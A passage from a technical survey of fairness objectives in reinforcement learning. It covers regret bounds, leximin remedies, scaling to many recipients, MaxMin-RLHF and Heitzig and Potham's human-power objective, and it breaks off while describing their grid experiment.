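The average regret per episode falls in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many episodes halve it. For the minimum and Gini welfare, the bounds don't depend on the number of recipients n, because all the returns depend on the same transition probabilities and the error in welfare is never larger than the largest error in any one recipient's return. These bounds apply to one central controller. If each of n agents picks its own action, A becomes the number of joint actions, so with ten agents and four actions each, the factor √A grows from 2 to 1,024.

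The upper bound for Nash welfare is exponentially larger in n than the bound for the minimum, mostly because Nash welfare can take much larger values. A product of n returns can be as large as H^n, while the minimum can't exceed H. Dividing each bound by the largest possible value of its objective leaves nHS√(AT) for Nash welfare and HS√(AT) for the minimum, which differ only by a factor of n.

*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025), which covers problems with a single state, seems to disagree, concluding that stricter fairness criteria need more samples. The likely explanation is a different choice of recipients. In the bandit work by Barman and colleagues that Mandal and Gan cite, a new person arrives in each round and welfare covers all of them. People who arrive while the learner is still exploring are likely to be among the worst off, and a stricter criterion gives their losses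 more weight. Recipients who take part throughout can make up for a bad early episode later.

For recipients who take part in every episode, Mandal and Gan also consider a weaker kind of regret, which compares the best achievable minimum with the lowest *total* that any recipient gets over all episodes. An algorithm that adjusts weights on the recipients reduces the bound by a factor of H, to HS√(AT). But this weaker regret can be low even when the policy in each episode is unfair. In the one-state problem with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), suppose each episode lasts one step and the learner alternates between the first two actions. Over 1,000 episodes, both recipients get a total of 1,500, so the weaker regret is zero. The ordinary regret is 1,500, because the policy in each episode gives one recipient 0.

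Even the stricter regret doesn't detect the leximin problem. If the learner runs policy V for 1,000 episodes, its regret for the minimum is only 10, but the other two recipients lose about 3,550 each.

### Posterior sampling

Agarwal and Aggarwal explore by random sampling instead of optimism. Their learner counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and turns the counts into a probability distribution over possible transition models. It draws a model from this distribution, computes the best policy for that model, and follows the policy until it has visited some state-action pair as often in this phase as in all earlier phases combined, then draws a new model. When data are scarce, the sampled models vary widely, and so do the policies the learner tries.

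After T steps, the bound on the gap between the best achievable welfare and the welfare of the average rewards so far is on the order of

L K D S A √(A/T),

leaving out logarithmic factors. K is the number of recipients, and L measures how much welfare can change when returns change. D is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. Unlike the bound in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, this one grows with the number of recipients. With 100 of them, the factor K means 10,000 times as many steps for the same guarantee. But K appears because the proof adds up all the recipients' errors. For the minimum, only the largest error matters, so a proof for that case could probably replace K with a logarithm.

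The proof also relies on too strong a claim, that each recipient's average reward approaches what that recipient would get under the optimal policy. This can fail when two nearly identical models have optimal policies that treat a recipient very differently, as with V and the mixture. The two models' optimal minima are still almost equal, so the conclusion about welfare probably holds, but it needs a different argument.

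Learning a model can greatly reduce the data needed for training. At the simulated base station, posterior sampling trained on 5,000 steps and did about as well as Agarwal and Aggarwal's policy gradient, which trained on 36 million. But the problem had at most 64 states, and the method needs a table of all transitions.

### Judging policies instead of actions

Cousins and colleagues argue that regret and similar measures fit welfare objectives poorly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one can count how often the learner takes a bad action. Under a welfare objective, though, an action is fair or unfair only as part of a policy. If the best policy takes each of two actions half the time, seeing the learner take one of them doesn't show whether it made a mistake.

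At each step in their framework, Kwik-Af, the learner either takes an exploratory action or outputs a whole policy. With high probability, every policy it outputs must have welfare within ε of the best, and the learner may take only a limited number of exploratory actions over its lifetime. An adversary can move the learner to any state after each policy and can change the welfare function at any step. Cousins and colleagues show that an algorithm called E4 meets these conditions with a polynomial number of exploratory actions.

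The Kwik-Af guarantee protects the people affected more strongly than low regret does, because average regret can be low even when some of the policies used are very unfair. It also separates exploration from normal use, so an operator could explore in a simulator or with people who have consented. But the guarantee covers only the welfare function. V's minimum is within 0.01 of the best, so a Kwik-Af learner for maximin could output V.

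Their examples also show why the welfare objective has to guide the learner's exploration. Suppose three actions give two recipients rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 2/3). Maximin selects the third action, since mixing the first two equally gives each recipient only 1/2. If the two recipients took turns controlling exploration, each would soon settle on their own favourite. The learner would then have little data on the third action, so its estimates would be noisiest for the action it most needs to evaluate.

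A learner can also oscillate even when every return is exact. Policy iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly picks the policy that would be best if later returns stayed as they are under the current policy. If only the first two actions are available and the current policy always takes the first, the second recipient's predicted future return is zero, so maximin switches entirely to the second action. The next iteration switches back, and the switching continues forever if γ is at least 1/2.

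### What each remedy fixes

Smoothing makes it less important to know who is worst off, because small errors hardly change the weights unless τ is very low. It can also prevent the jump to V. The soft minimum is higher for the leximin mixture than for the misread V if τ is above about 0.015, which is close to the size of the error. Generalised Gini welfare is also higher for the mixture unless each weight is more than about 356 times the next.

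However, the learner still underrates equal outcomes with smoothing. In the example with 100 recipients, the soft minimum at τ = 0.1 is 4.54 for the policy that gives everyone 5 and 4.90 for the policy that leaves one recipient with 4.9. The learner therefore makes the same mistake as before by preferring the second policy, but more data will no longer correct it.

**Slow weight updates**, as in ERAM, reduce noise without changing the objective. ERAM's weights depend on a running average of past estimates, in which each estimate counts β times as much as the one after it. If the policy is barely changing, a β of 0.67 cuts the noise by more than half, which reduces the chance of misordering 2.0 and 2.1 from 24% to about 6%, and a β of 0.9 reduces that chance to about 0.1%. But the average includes returns from older policies. At β = 0.9, its data are nine updates old on average, so the weights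 lag if the policy changes quickly. Slow updates also don't prevent the leximin jump if an error persists.

**Tolerances** address the jump directly by letting the later stages of leximin lower the worst-off recipient's return slightly, for example to within 0.05 of the best estimate. If V is wrongly estimated as 2.01, the first recipient is guaranteed 1.96. The mixture of X and Y meets that guarantee, so the second stage finds a return of 5.57 for the others.

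A tolerance limits the effect of estimation error whenever policies can be random. In that case, the best level at the second stage is a concave function of the level guaranteed at the first. A concave function can jump only at an endpoint of its domain, and exact leximin operates at the upper endpoint because it guarantees the highest possible level. With a tolerance t, an error of e in the guaranteed level changes the second level by at most R·e/(t − e), where R is the range of possible second levels. If R is 10, t is 0.5 and e is 0.02, the change is at most 0.42. These effects can compound over many stages, and the worst-off recipient may lose up to t. A tolerance also leads to a different solution in cases like the classifier example, where it lowers the second-highest error rate and raises the third.

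**Confidence bounds** are most useful when the amount of data differs between policies or recipients. Ranking policies by their lowest plausible return protects against choosing one that looks good because of a few lucky episodes. If every estimate has the same margin of error, subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. For recipients, such bounds can reinforce the bias towards those with little data, though they also show when two recipients can't be distinguished and should be treated as tied. Ordinary confidence bounds become unreliable if the learner checks them repeatedly and stops when the result is favourable. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* gives welfare bounds that stay valid at every check, for resource allocation under a wide class of welfare functions. Neural networks rarely come with reliable margins of error, so confidence bounds are easiest to use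 in small problems.

### An experiment to decide between them

Existing comparisons don't separate the effect of spreading out the weights from the effect of changing them slowly. In the traffic experiments, ERAM did both and beat a learner that put all the weight on the lowest estimate. A better test would train the same policy-gradient learner with all four combinations of concentrated or spread-out weights and fast or slow weight updates. The problem would be small enough for a linear programme to compute the true returns and the exact maximin and leximin solutions.

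Each combination should run with 10, 100 and 1,000 episodes per update, and once with exact returns. If noise is the main problem, the learner with concentrated weights and fast updates should catch up as the number of episodes rises. If it still does badly with exact returns, the cause is overcorrection, as in policy iteration, and collecting more data won't help.

For leximin, the problem should include several policies like V, whose lowest returns are within a standard error of the best. Researchers could run the leximin stages with a tolerance of zero, one, two or five standard errors and compare the results with those of a soft-minimum learner with τ set to the same nonzero values, since the soft minimum isn't defined at zero. They should score the resulting policies by their true returns at every rank, because the estimated minimum is biased, and use enough training runs to count rare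 jumps. If the soft minimum avoids the jumps as reliably as the tolerances do and leaves the worst-off recipient no worse off, there would be little reason to run leximin's stages on noisy estimates.

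## What happens as the number of people and states grows

Most of the experiments described so far had between 2 and 16 recipients, while a phone network or a public service may have millions. Some computations are still fast at that scale, such as sorting a million returns, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second. Others need exponentially more computing time or memory as the problem grows, so a faster computer makes little difference.

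The table compares four approaches for n recipients, S states, A actions and m learning agents. The third column gives the size of the exact problem when one controller knows all the rewards and transition probabilities. The last column lists the largest of the experiments above, though other researchers may have run larger ones.

| Approach | Recipients | States and actions | Learning agents | Largest experiment |
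|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth substitute | n exponentials or powers per update | SA variables, non-linear objective | m policy updates, one after another | 10 agents, Zimmer and colleagues |
| Adversary | n exponentials per update | SA + 1 variables | One policy over all joint actions | 16 lanes, Byeon and colleagues |
| Gini weights | Sorting n returns per update | SA + n(n+1) variables | About m² messages per step | 16 computers, Siddique and colleagues |
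| Leximin stages | Up to n complete optimisations | Up to SA + n(n+1) + 1 variables per stage | No tested method | None in deep reinforcement learning |

The entries for learning agents describe particular algorithms, such as Xu and colleagues' alpha-fair method in the first row and the central version of SOTO in the third.

For the first three approaches, setting the weights takes almost no computation. The learner still has to estimate n returns, but one neural network can output them all. Leximin takes more computation because each stage is a separate optimisation. If each stage took as long as ERAM's 111-minute training run on four roads, 1,000 stages would take 77 days.

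The number of states is usually the bigger problem, because each new recipient tends to add its own state, which multiplies the number of joint states. If the recipients are machines that can each be in one of three conditions, 10 machines have 59,049 joint states and 300 machines have about 10^143. Joint actions multiply in the same way unless each agent has its own policy, but using separate policies may lower the best achievable minimum.

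The ways round these limits rely on some special structure in the problem.

### Groups that overlap

In some problems, the recipients are groups of people, and one person can belong to many groups. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) gives each state a list of attributes, such as the demographics of a neighbourhood. A reward earned in a state goes to every group that includes the state. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d intersections, so 20 attributes give over a million groups. Checking each attribute separately isn't enough, because a policy can serve both women and poor people well on average while neglecting poor women.

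Their method is a game between a learner and a regulator, which has the same role as ERAM's adversary. In each round, the regulator adds random noise to the rewards seen so far, searches for the group with the lowest total, and puts all its weight on that group, so it doesn't store a weight for every group. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the best policy for the weighted reward. The noise makes the regulator's rule "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds it does nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice of group. Because the learner always gives its best response, a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds is close to maximin.

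T rounds therefore take T calls to the reinforcement learning algorithm and T calls to an optimiser that finds the worst-off group. If the states fit in a table, the theorem requires T to be at least the larger of

32C²S⁶/x² and (2C²/x²) ln(2G/δ),

where C is the most weight the regulator can use, G is the number of groups, x is the tolerance and δ is the chance of failure. With C = 1, x = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second expression is about 3,500 for 2^20 groups and only 6,300 for 2^40. The first is 3.2 billion for just ten states. (The proof seems to need only the third power of S, which would reduce this to 3.2 million.) So the number of groups adds little to the cost, but the number of states can add a great deal.

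A second version removes the dependence on S under two assumptions. First, the reinforcement learning algorithm must be able to solve the large problem for any single weighted reward, which deep learners can't guarantee. Second, the groups must have a small separator set, which is a set of states such that any two groups differ on at least one of them. Groups defined by combinations of d yes-or-no attributes have a separator set of size d.

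Plain maximin is a poor objective for so many groups. Rewards are never negative, so a group receives at least as much as any narrower group inside it, and one of the narrowest groups has the lowest reward. With 20 attributes and 1,000 states, nearly all the groups defined by all 20 attributes contain no states. These groups get no reward, so the minimum is zero under every policy. Eaton and colleagues note that each group can instead have its own minimum level of reward, which solves the problem but requires someone to choose the levels.

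The result is also a mixture of policies, so a single policy drawn from it can leave a group with nothing. Eaton and colleagues propose to penalise shortfalls without giving credit for surpluses, but their appendix applies the penalty to each group's average over the whole mixture. They note that the same mixtures remain feasible, so a coin flip between two policies that each favour a different group would still avoid the penalty.

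Their experiment covers a much smaller case than the theory does. It uses a simpler algorithm, FairFictRL, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, and it can be exponentially slow in the worst case. An agent moves around one small network whose nodes are divided into three groups by number of connections. Under the best unfair policy, the agent goes to a well-connected node and stays there, earning a reward of 0.3 per step. When each group had to receive at least 0.04 per step, the learned mixture of policies met the requirement within a few rounds. Raising the requirement made the groups' rewards more equal but lowered the total reward. The three groups don't overlap, so the experiment provides no evidence about large numbers of intersecting groups.

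### Participants who are interchangeable

*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* relies on symmetry instead. Its model has one "major" process, such as a taxi platform that sets prices, and many "minor" processes, such as the taxis. The minor processes are weakly coupled, meaning they would run independently if they didn't share a constraint, such as the number of waiting passengers. The objective is the platform's return plus λ times the participants' welfare, measured by the minimum, generalised Gini welfare or a similar function.

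If the participants are identical, fairness between them does not reduce their average return. Randomly assigning the roles in a policy that maximises the average return gives everyone an expected return equal to that average. No policy does better under any welfare function that is concave and impartial and gives a list of equal returns their common value. In the one-state problem, random assignment produces the maximin solution, the even mixture that gives each recipient 1.5 per step. This mixture is also the leximin solution, because no other list with an average of 1.5 or less ranks above (1.5, 1.5).

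This requires all participants to have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The starting distribution must not favour anyone, and the platform must respond only to how many participants do something, regardless of who they are.

Under these conditions, the controller only needs to know how many participants are in each state. For 300 machines with three possible states each, this reduces the 10^143 joint states to 45,451. The taxi problem is harder because there are nearly 10^24 ways to distribute 300 taxis over 15 zones, even ignoring how far each one still has to drive. The method therefore uses a neural network that takes the proportion of taxis in each state as its input, so the input size doesn't grow with the fleet.

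With two to five machines, the learned policy could be compared with the exact solution. Its Gini score stayed within 0.5% of the optimum under one set of repair costs. Under the other, the shortfall grew from 0.5% with two machines to 6% with five, although training one network on several fleet sizes reduced it to under 4%.

The taxi simulation used New York trip records and 60 to 300 taxis, far more recipients than in the experiments in the table. The method scored 19% to 26% higher than one that also learned prices but looked only one step ahead when assigning taxis. The time to choose an action rose from 2.9 to 6.7 milliseconds as the fleet grew. But the score adds the platform's fees to the drivers' Gini welfare, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the worst-off driver earned more.

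Counting taxis also doesn't determine which taxi gets which trip. In a smaller simulation with up to 60 taxis, always choosing the lowest-numbered taxis left the average return about the same but clearly reduced Gini welfare. Choosing at random among taxis in the same state avoided this.

Symmetry treats participants as interchangeable, which makes the problem easier partly by excluding the people maximin is meant to protect, such as a driver who has a slower car or can't work in some zones. Even identical drivers are equal only before their starting zones are known, and one who starts in a quiet zone may expect to earn less from then on. The proposed extension divides participants into a few types and counts how many of each type are in each state. Random assignment would then equalise returns within each type, leaving a maximin problem with one recipient per type.

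### What fairness costs in a large market

Even if a maximin policy is easy to compute, it may greatly reduce total utility. The price of fairness is the fraction of the best possible total that a fair allocation gives up. In the worst case, it can approach 100% as the number of agents grows. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) shows that it can instead vanish if agents' valuations are random.

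They study a single allocation of indivisible goods, with no states and no learning. Each agent's value for each good is an independent draw from the same distribution. Suppose there are N agents and N goods, with each agent connected to the goods worth at least v to them. Everybody can get at least v exactly when these connections allow a perfect matching, which gives every agent a different good. Erdős and Rényi proved that, when N is large, a perfect matching becomes likely once each agent has slightly more than ln N connections on average. The highest achievable minimum is therefore close to the value that a random draw exceeds with probability (ln N)/N.

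For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this predicts a minimum of about 0.993 with 1,000 agents. No allocation can give the agents more than 1 on average, so the price of fairness is under 1%. For exponentially distributed values with a mean of 1, the best minimum is about ln N − ln ln N, or 5.0 with 1,000 agents. Giving every good to whoever values it most would yield an average of 7.5, so the price could be as high as 34%. With a million agents, this upper bound is still 22%. Glazner and Leshem prove that the price tends to zero for both distributions, but their simulations confirm that convergence can be very slow.

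The result also holds with L goods per agent, for any fixed whole number L, as long as very high values are rare enough. If the number of agents is fixed and the values have finite variance, giving each good to the agent who values it most comes close to the best minimum as the number of goods grows.

All of this depends on no agent being systematically harder to satisfy than the others. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and there are many goods per agent, but a tenth of the agents get only a tenth as much value from any good. A maximin allocation must then give each of these agents about ten times as many goods as it gives each of the others. This group receives about 53% of the goods, and total value falls about 47% below its maximum, however large the market is.

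### Language models and groups of annotators

Developers of language models face a similar problem when the people who judge a model's answers disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The language model is then trained to earn a high predicted reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. If 70% of annotators prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, a single reward model scores short answers higher, and the language model may never give the minority the long answers they prefer.

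*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives an impossibility result for using a single reward model to align a language model with diverse preferences. Its method instead learns a separate reward model for each group using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and refitting the groups' reward models. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B (about 7 billion parameters) and report that it works well when preferences differ.

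*MPO* (2025) points out that this approach is unstable to train because it has to balance competing objectives, and that it takes a lot of computation because it trains several reward models and then runs reinforcement learning. *MPO* instead proposes mixing preferences in post-processing, which takes less computation.

The language model only has to generate each answer once, no matter how many groups there are, but every reward model has to score it. Ten separate reward models the size of Tulu2-7B would take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, though groups could share most of a network.

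More groups also make it harder to say who is worst off. Comparisons between answers determine only differences in reward, so adding 3 to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but can move that group from last place to first. Developers have to choose a common reference point, such as each group's average reward under the original model, and a common scale. If the algorithm is set to find two groups when there are three, it may merge a small minority into a larger group, and maximizing the minimum group reward then no longer protects that minority.

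### A test of scale

A useful benchmark would increase the numbers of recipients, states and learning agents one at a time, and include problems whose exact solution is known at every size.

To test how the number of recipients affects learning, researchers could start with a problem small enough to solve with a linear programme and replace each recipient with 1,000 copies. The copies would have the same true rewards, but the learner would see each copy's rewards with independent noise. The maximin and leximin policies stay the same. So does the policy that maximises the soft minimum, because copying only subtracts τ ln 1,000 from every policy's score. If the lowest true return falls as the number of copies grows, the learner is the cause. This test doesn't isolate the learner's effect when the objective uses Gini weights that halve at each rank, because copying recipients changes that objective.

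To test how a learner copes with more states, researchers could combine many small problems that don't affect one another, without telling the learner that they are separate. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of problems, but the best achievable minimum is just the lowest of the separate problems' best minimums. Assigning a different agent to each problem can also test how learning works with many agents. Some versions should include one recipient in a thousand who is much harder to serve than the rest, since a learner could neglect that person with almost no effect on the average.

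A method could reasonably be called scalable if its lowest true return stayed within, say, 5% of the optimum as the number of recipients grew from 10 to 10,000, and its computation grew roughly in proportion to that number. None of the experiments above comes close to showing this. Simulated road junctions, which several research groups use, are the nearest thing to a shared benchmark, but the largest simulation has only 16 recipients. The taxi simulation has 300, but they are all identical. It would test fairness better if some taxis had higher costs or were barred from certain zones, although the exact solution would then be available only for small fleets.

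## Applying these methods to human power

The methods above take each recipient's rewards as given. An AI system told to protect the people with the least power also needs a way to measure power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and builds an objective for an AI system on that definition. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the objective and derives most of it from axioms. The formulas below come from the 2026 paper unless noted.

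They are concerned that automated decisions could gradually take control away from people. The AI considers every goal that a person might have, rather than trying to learn what anyone wants, because people's goals change and are hard to infer. This requires a world model, which predicts how actions change the state of the world, and a model of how each person would act if they had a particular goal.

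### From goals to bits

A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. For person h and goal g, the goal-attainment capability is

C_h,g(s) = 1 if state s attains the goal, and γ_h E[C_h,g(s′)] otherwise,

where s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor. If the process ends without attaining the goal, C is 0. So C is the probability that the person attains the goal, with later attainment counting for less.

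Individual power combines these capabilities over all possible goals:

I_h(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_h,g(s)^ζ.

Someone who can choose among eight goals, and is sure to attain whichever they choose at once, has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Each further bit doubles the effective number of goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. With ζ at 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, a person whose eight options each succeed half the time has only log₂(8 × 1/4) = 1 bit. At the same ζ, if γ_h is 0.99, delaying all of a person's goals by 34 steps reduces their power by about 1 bit.

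Extra options can reduce a person's power if they make mistakes. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option that serves their goal as any particular other option. A menu of 19 options then gives them 2.4 bits of power, but a menu of 100 gives only 1.5, because they pick a wrong option more often. An older measure, "empowerment", doesn't account for such mistakes. It is the most information that a person's actions could carry about the states that follow.

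### Combining people's power

To combine the powers of different people in the same state, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s)),

where ξ, the inequality aversion, is greater than 0. Since 2^(−ξI) equals exp(−ξI ln 2), P is ξ times the soft minimum of people's powers at a temperature of τ = 1/(ξ ln 2). By the soft minimum's error bound, P/ξ is at most the lowest power and at least the lowest power minus (log₂ n)/ξ.

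Suppose Chloe has 1 bit while Ana and Ben have 3 bits each. At ξ = 1, P is 0.42, and Chloe has 67% of the weight. At ξ = 3, P/ξ is 0.99, close to Chloe's 1 bit, and she has 97% of the weight.

P also ranks states the same way as alpha-fairness applied to the effective number of goals each person can attain, 2^(I_h), with α = 1 + ξ, so ξ = 1 corresponds to α = 2.

The formula for P follows from axioms about how P should rank states. The basic axioms require that P depends only on how much power people have and not on who has it, that P changes continuously and rises whenever anyone's power rises, and that people who have the same power in two states don't affect how those states rank. P must then be an increasing function of a sum Σ_h f(I_h).

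An axiom called delay invariance narrows down f. It requires the ranking of states to stay the same if everyone's goals take longer to attain, which shrinks every C by the same factor and so lowers every I_h by the same number of bits. Only three kinds of f have this property: one proportional to I, one that grows exponentially with I, and one of the form −2^(−ξI). The first gives the total number of bits, and the second favours concentrating power. The Pigou–Dalton principle, applied to power instead of returns, leaves only the third. Heitzig and Potham get the same result from a different axiom, "limited trade-off", under which no gain to one person can offset a large enough loss to another, equally powerful person.

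Two further axioms fix the details. Adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, which rules out an added constant in f. If there is only one person, their power across two unrelated parts of life must equal the sum of their power in each, which makes the outer function a logarithm.

These axioms rule out maximin itself, because the minimum doesn't rise when a better-off person gains power. They allow any positive ξ, so P can come as close to maximin as the designer likes.

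The derivation has a gap. Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to at least one possible goal. Some C therefore equals 1 in every state, so the capabilities never all shrink by a common factor, and delay invariance never applies. Their 2025 version requires only that every course of events eventually attains some goal. This weaker condition, which the examples below use, removes the conflict and also allows power to be negative.

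A changing population causes a different problem, because P rises whenever someone leaves. Each person adds a positive term to the sum inside the logarithm, and the least powerful person adds the largest, so P rises most if that person leaves. The model keeps the population fixed, but Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings.

### How large ξ has to be

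In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last binary choice. When two people have 1 bit each, the sum of 2^(−I_h) is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so no gain to the other can make up for the loss.

But gains to two other people can offset the loss of one person's only choice. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. If the first person loses their only choice and the other two each get five options instead of two, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so P rises. Smaller losses are easier to offset. By their calculation, P also rises when a person with many options loses one, if someone with the same number gains two or someone with twice as many gains five.

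In 2026, they generalised the rule. If up to 2^ξ − 1 other people have 1 bit each, no increase in their power can justify reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. The table shows this limit for several values of ξ. The last two columns show how errors in a person's estimated power change their weight relative to everyone else's.

| ξ | Others whose gains can't outweigh the loss of one person's last bit | Weight if the AI underestimates the person's goals by 10% | Weight if the AI counts twice as many goals as it should |
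|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 times | 1/2 |
| 5 | 31 | 1.7 times | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2.9 times | about 1/1,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 8.2 times | about 1/1,000,000 |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | 32 times | about 1/8,600,000,000 |

For one person to outweigh a million others who have 1 bit more power, ξ must therefore be about 20, or about 33 for the whole world's population. Smaller differences require a larger ξ. To guarantee that a difference of 0.1 bits in the lowest power outweighs everything else among a million people, ξ must be about 200.

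A high ξ also magnifies errors. At ξ = 20, a 10% underestimate of the effective number of goals a person can attain multiplies that person's weight by 0.9^(−20), or about 8. If the AI instead underestimates each attainment probability by 10%, squaring the probabilities turns this into a 19% error, and the weight rises about 68-fold. Overestimates lower the weight, so the AI may neglect a powerless person because it slightly overestimates their power. An error of the same percentage for everyone does no harm, since it changes all the weights by the same factor.

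The last column of the table shows a more basic problem, which is that the number of goals depends on how finely the designer or the world model divides up the world. "Travel to France" could be one goal or two, "travel to Paris" and "travel to Lyon". If one person's list splits every attainable goal in two, that person's measured power rises by one bit, although nothing in their life has changed. Heitzig and Potham say that using capabilities between 0 and 1 avoids the usual problem of comparing different people's utilities. They also recognise that some goals may have many more variations than others, and the number of goals still has to be comparable between people. Their alternative is to treat every possible state as a goal, which makes the list depend on how detailed the world model is.

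Assumptions about people's rationality have a similar effect. With four options, a person who is 20 times as likely to pick the right one as any particular wrong one has 1.6 bits of power. If the AI assumes the person is only about seven times as likely, it calculates 1.0 bits. At ξ = 20, that assumption alone increases the person's weight by a factor of about 3,000.

### Combining people before time

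The final step combines P over future states into long-term power:

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[ (Σ_u γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−η P(s_u)))^ρ ],

where the sum runs over times u from t onwards and γ_r is the AI's discount factor. The parameter η sets how averse the AI is to uneven power over time, and ρ sets how averse it is to uncertainty.

When ρ is 1, the objective has a familiar structure. Define a reward U(s) = −2^(−ηP(s)) and a value V(s) = −2^(−L(s)). Then

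V(s) = U(s) + γ_r E[V(s′)],

which is the recursion for an ordinary discounted return. Unlike maximin over returns, this objective has a recursion because the soft minimum compares people within each state, before the sum over time.

This order changes which policies count as fair. Suppose Ana has 1 bit and Ben has 3 for a few decades, and then they either swap places or stay put. P is nearly the same in every state either way, because it doesn't depend on who has less power. A measure of lifetime power, by contrast, could favour swapping. When turns are short, taking turns does help, because a person's power already includes goals they can attain later. With γ_h at 0.99, waiting ten steps for a turn reduces a person's power by only about 0.3 bits.

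The order also matters for lotteries. Under maximin over expected returns, a single coin flip is fair even if the loser gets nothing afterward. Under L, the AI counts the loser's low power in every state after the flip, regardless of who lost.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the opposite order, calculating each person's lifetime power first and then combining the results across people. They chose to combine power across people first, partly because this gives the AI a reward at each step and partly because it lets a designer compare the power of different generations.

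The parameters ξ and η also interact unexpectedly. With one person, P is ξ times that person's power, so the AI's attitudes to time and risk depend on the product ηξ. Suppose one action leaves the person with 10 bits of power with probability 99% and 0 bits otherwise, while another guarantees 1 bit. With ξ at 1 and η at 1.1, the AI prefers the gamble. If a designer raises ξ to 20 to protect minorities, the AI prefers the guaranteed 1 bit, even though there is nobody else to protect. Lowering η to 0.055 restores the original attitudes.

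The AI then chooses each action with probability

π(a|s) ∝ (−E[V(s′)])^(−β_r),

where the expectation assumes that the AI takes action a. Heitzig and Potham keep β_r finite, so that the AI doesn't pursue the measure to extremes when it misses some important aspect of power.

This soft choice works badly if ξ is high and there is someone the AI can't help. Suppose one person has 0 bits whatever the AI does, and another gets 1 bit from action a and 5 bits from action b. With η at 1 and β_r at 5, the AI chooses b about 87% of the time at ξ = 1. At ξ = 20, the first person's term is so much larger than the second's that both actions have nearly the same value, and the AI chooses almost at random. Always taking the best action would avoid this, but the actions' values differ by less than one part in a million, so small errors in the model could still reverse the choice.

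### A reward that depends on the policy

The recursion for V assumes a fixed policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for being in a state stays the same while the policy changes. Here, what people can attain depends on what the AI will do, so the reward changes as the AI learns.

For example, a person at a locked door might be able to attain four goals on this side and twelve more if the AI opens it. If the AI opens it with probability q, the person's power is log₂(4 + 12q²), ignoring discounting. That is 2 bits if the AI never opens the door, 2.8 if it does so half the time and 4 if it always does. An AI that hasn't yet learned to open doors therefore gets less reward for bringing someone to this door than it will once it has learned to.

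The recursion also doesn't make the AI's choices consistent over time. Suppose a person presses a button for tea or coffee, and the AI then makes one of them. Whichever drink it makes, the person attains one of the two goals and has the same power afterwards, so an AI that compares only the resulting states has no reason to make the drink the person ordered. If it picks at random, the person's power before pressing the button is log₂(2 × 1/4) = −1 bit, compared with 1 bit if the AI always obeys. Obeying would raise the person's power at that earlier step, but the AI chooses the drink after the step has passed.

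Binding commitments can solve this problem. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with one perfectly rational person, the AI does at least as well by committing in advance to the best fixed policy as by making any other commitment or none. Their examples of an obedient AI also assume that it can't break its commitments. A real system would need some mechanism to ensure this.

The 2026 paper assumes a finite world that never returns to an earlier state. In such a world, an algorithm can still compute a unique solution by working backwards from the final states. For each state, it computes the AI's action probabilities from the values of later states, then people's capabilities, their power and the state's own value.

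In most learning problems, the environment can return to earlier states. Heitzig and Potham proposed a two-phase method for these problems in 2025. The first phase learns how people would pursue each goal, assuming that the AI takes the worst action its commitments allow. The second phase keeps this model of people fixed and simultaneously learns the AI's policy, people's actual chances of attaining their goals, and the resulting reward.

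They expected the first phase to converge reliably but were less certain about the second. Ordinary value learning converges because each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together. The second phase's updates don't have this property, because the AI's policy affects people's power, which affects the reward, which affects the policy. A finite β_r limits how sharply the policy responds to errors but doesn't guarantee convergence. The 2026 paper relates the problem to performative reinforcement learning, where using a policy changes the rewards it receives.

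Even the first phase can have several solutions. In Heitzig and Potham's example, one action gives a person a reward of 1 and lets them choose again, while the other ends all further rewards. The better action is worth little to someone who expects to make mistakes later, so they choose it less reliably. This makes their expectation correct. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a rationality parameter of 0.2, the person could choose the better action about 63%, 93% or nearly 100% of the time, and each figure satisfies the published equations. (The figures printed in the paper do not.) The person's calculated power then depends on which solution the algorithm finds.

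### What researchers have tested

Heitzig and Potham's only experiment, from 2025, used a small grid with one AI-controlled robot and one person behind a locked door. Any open square could be the person's goal, and the robot didn't know which one it was. The robot's reward came only from the person's power. The experiment used tables instead of neural networks, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and β_r = 5.

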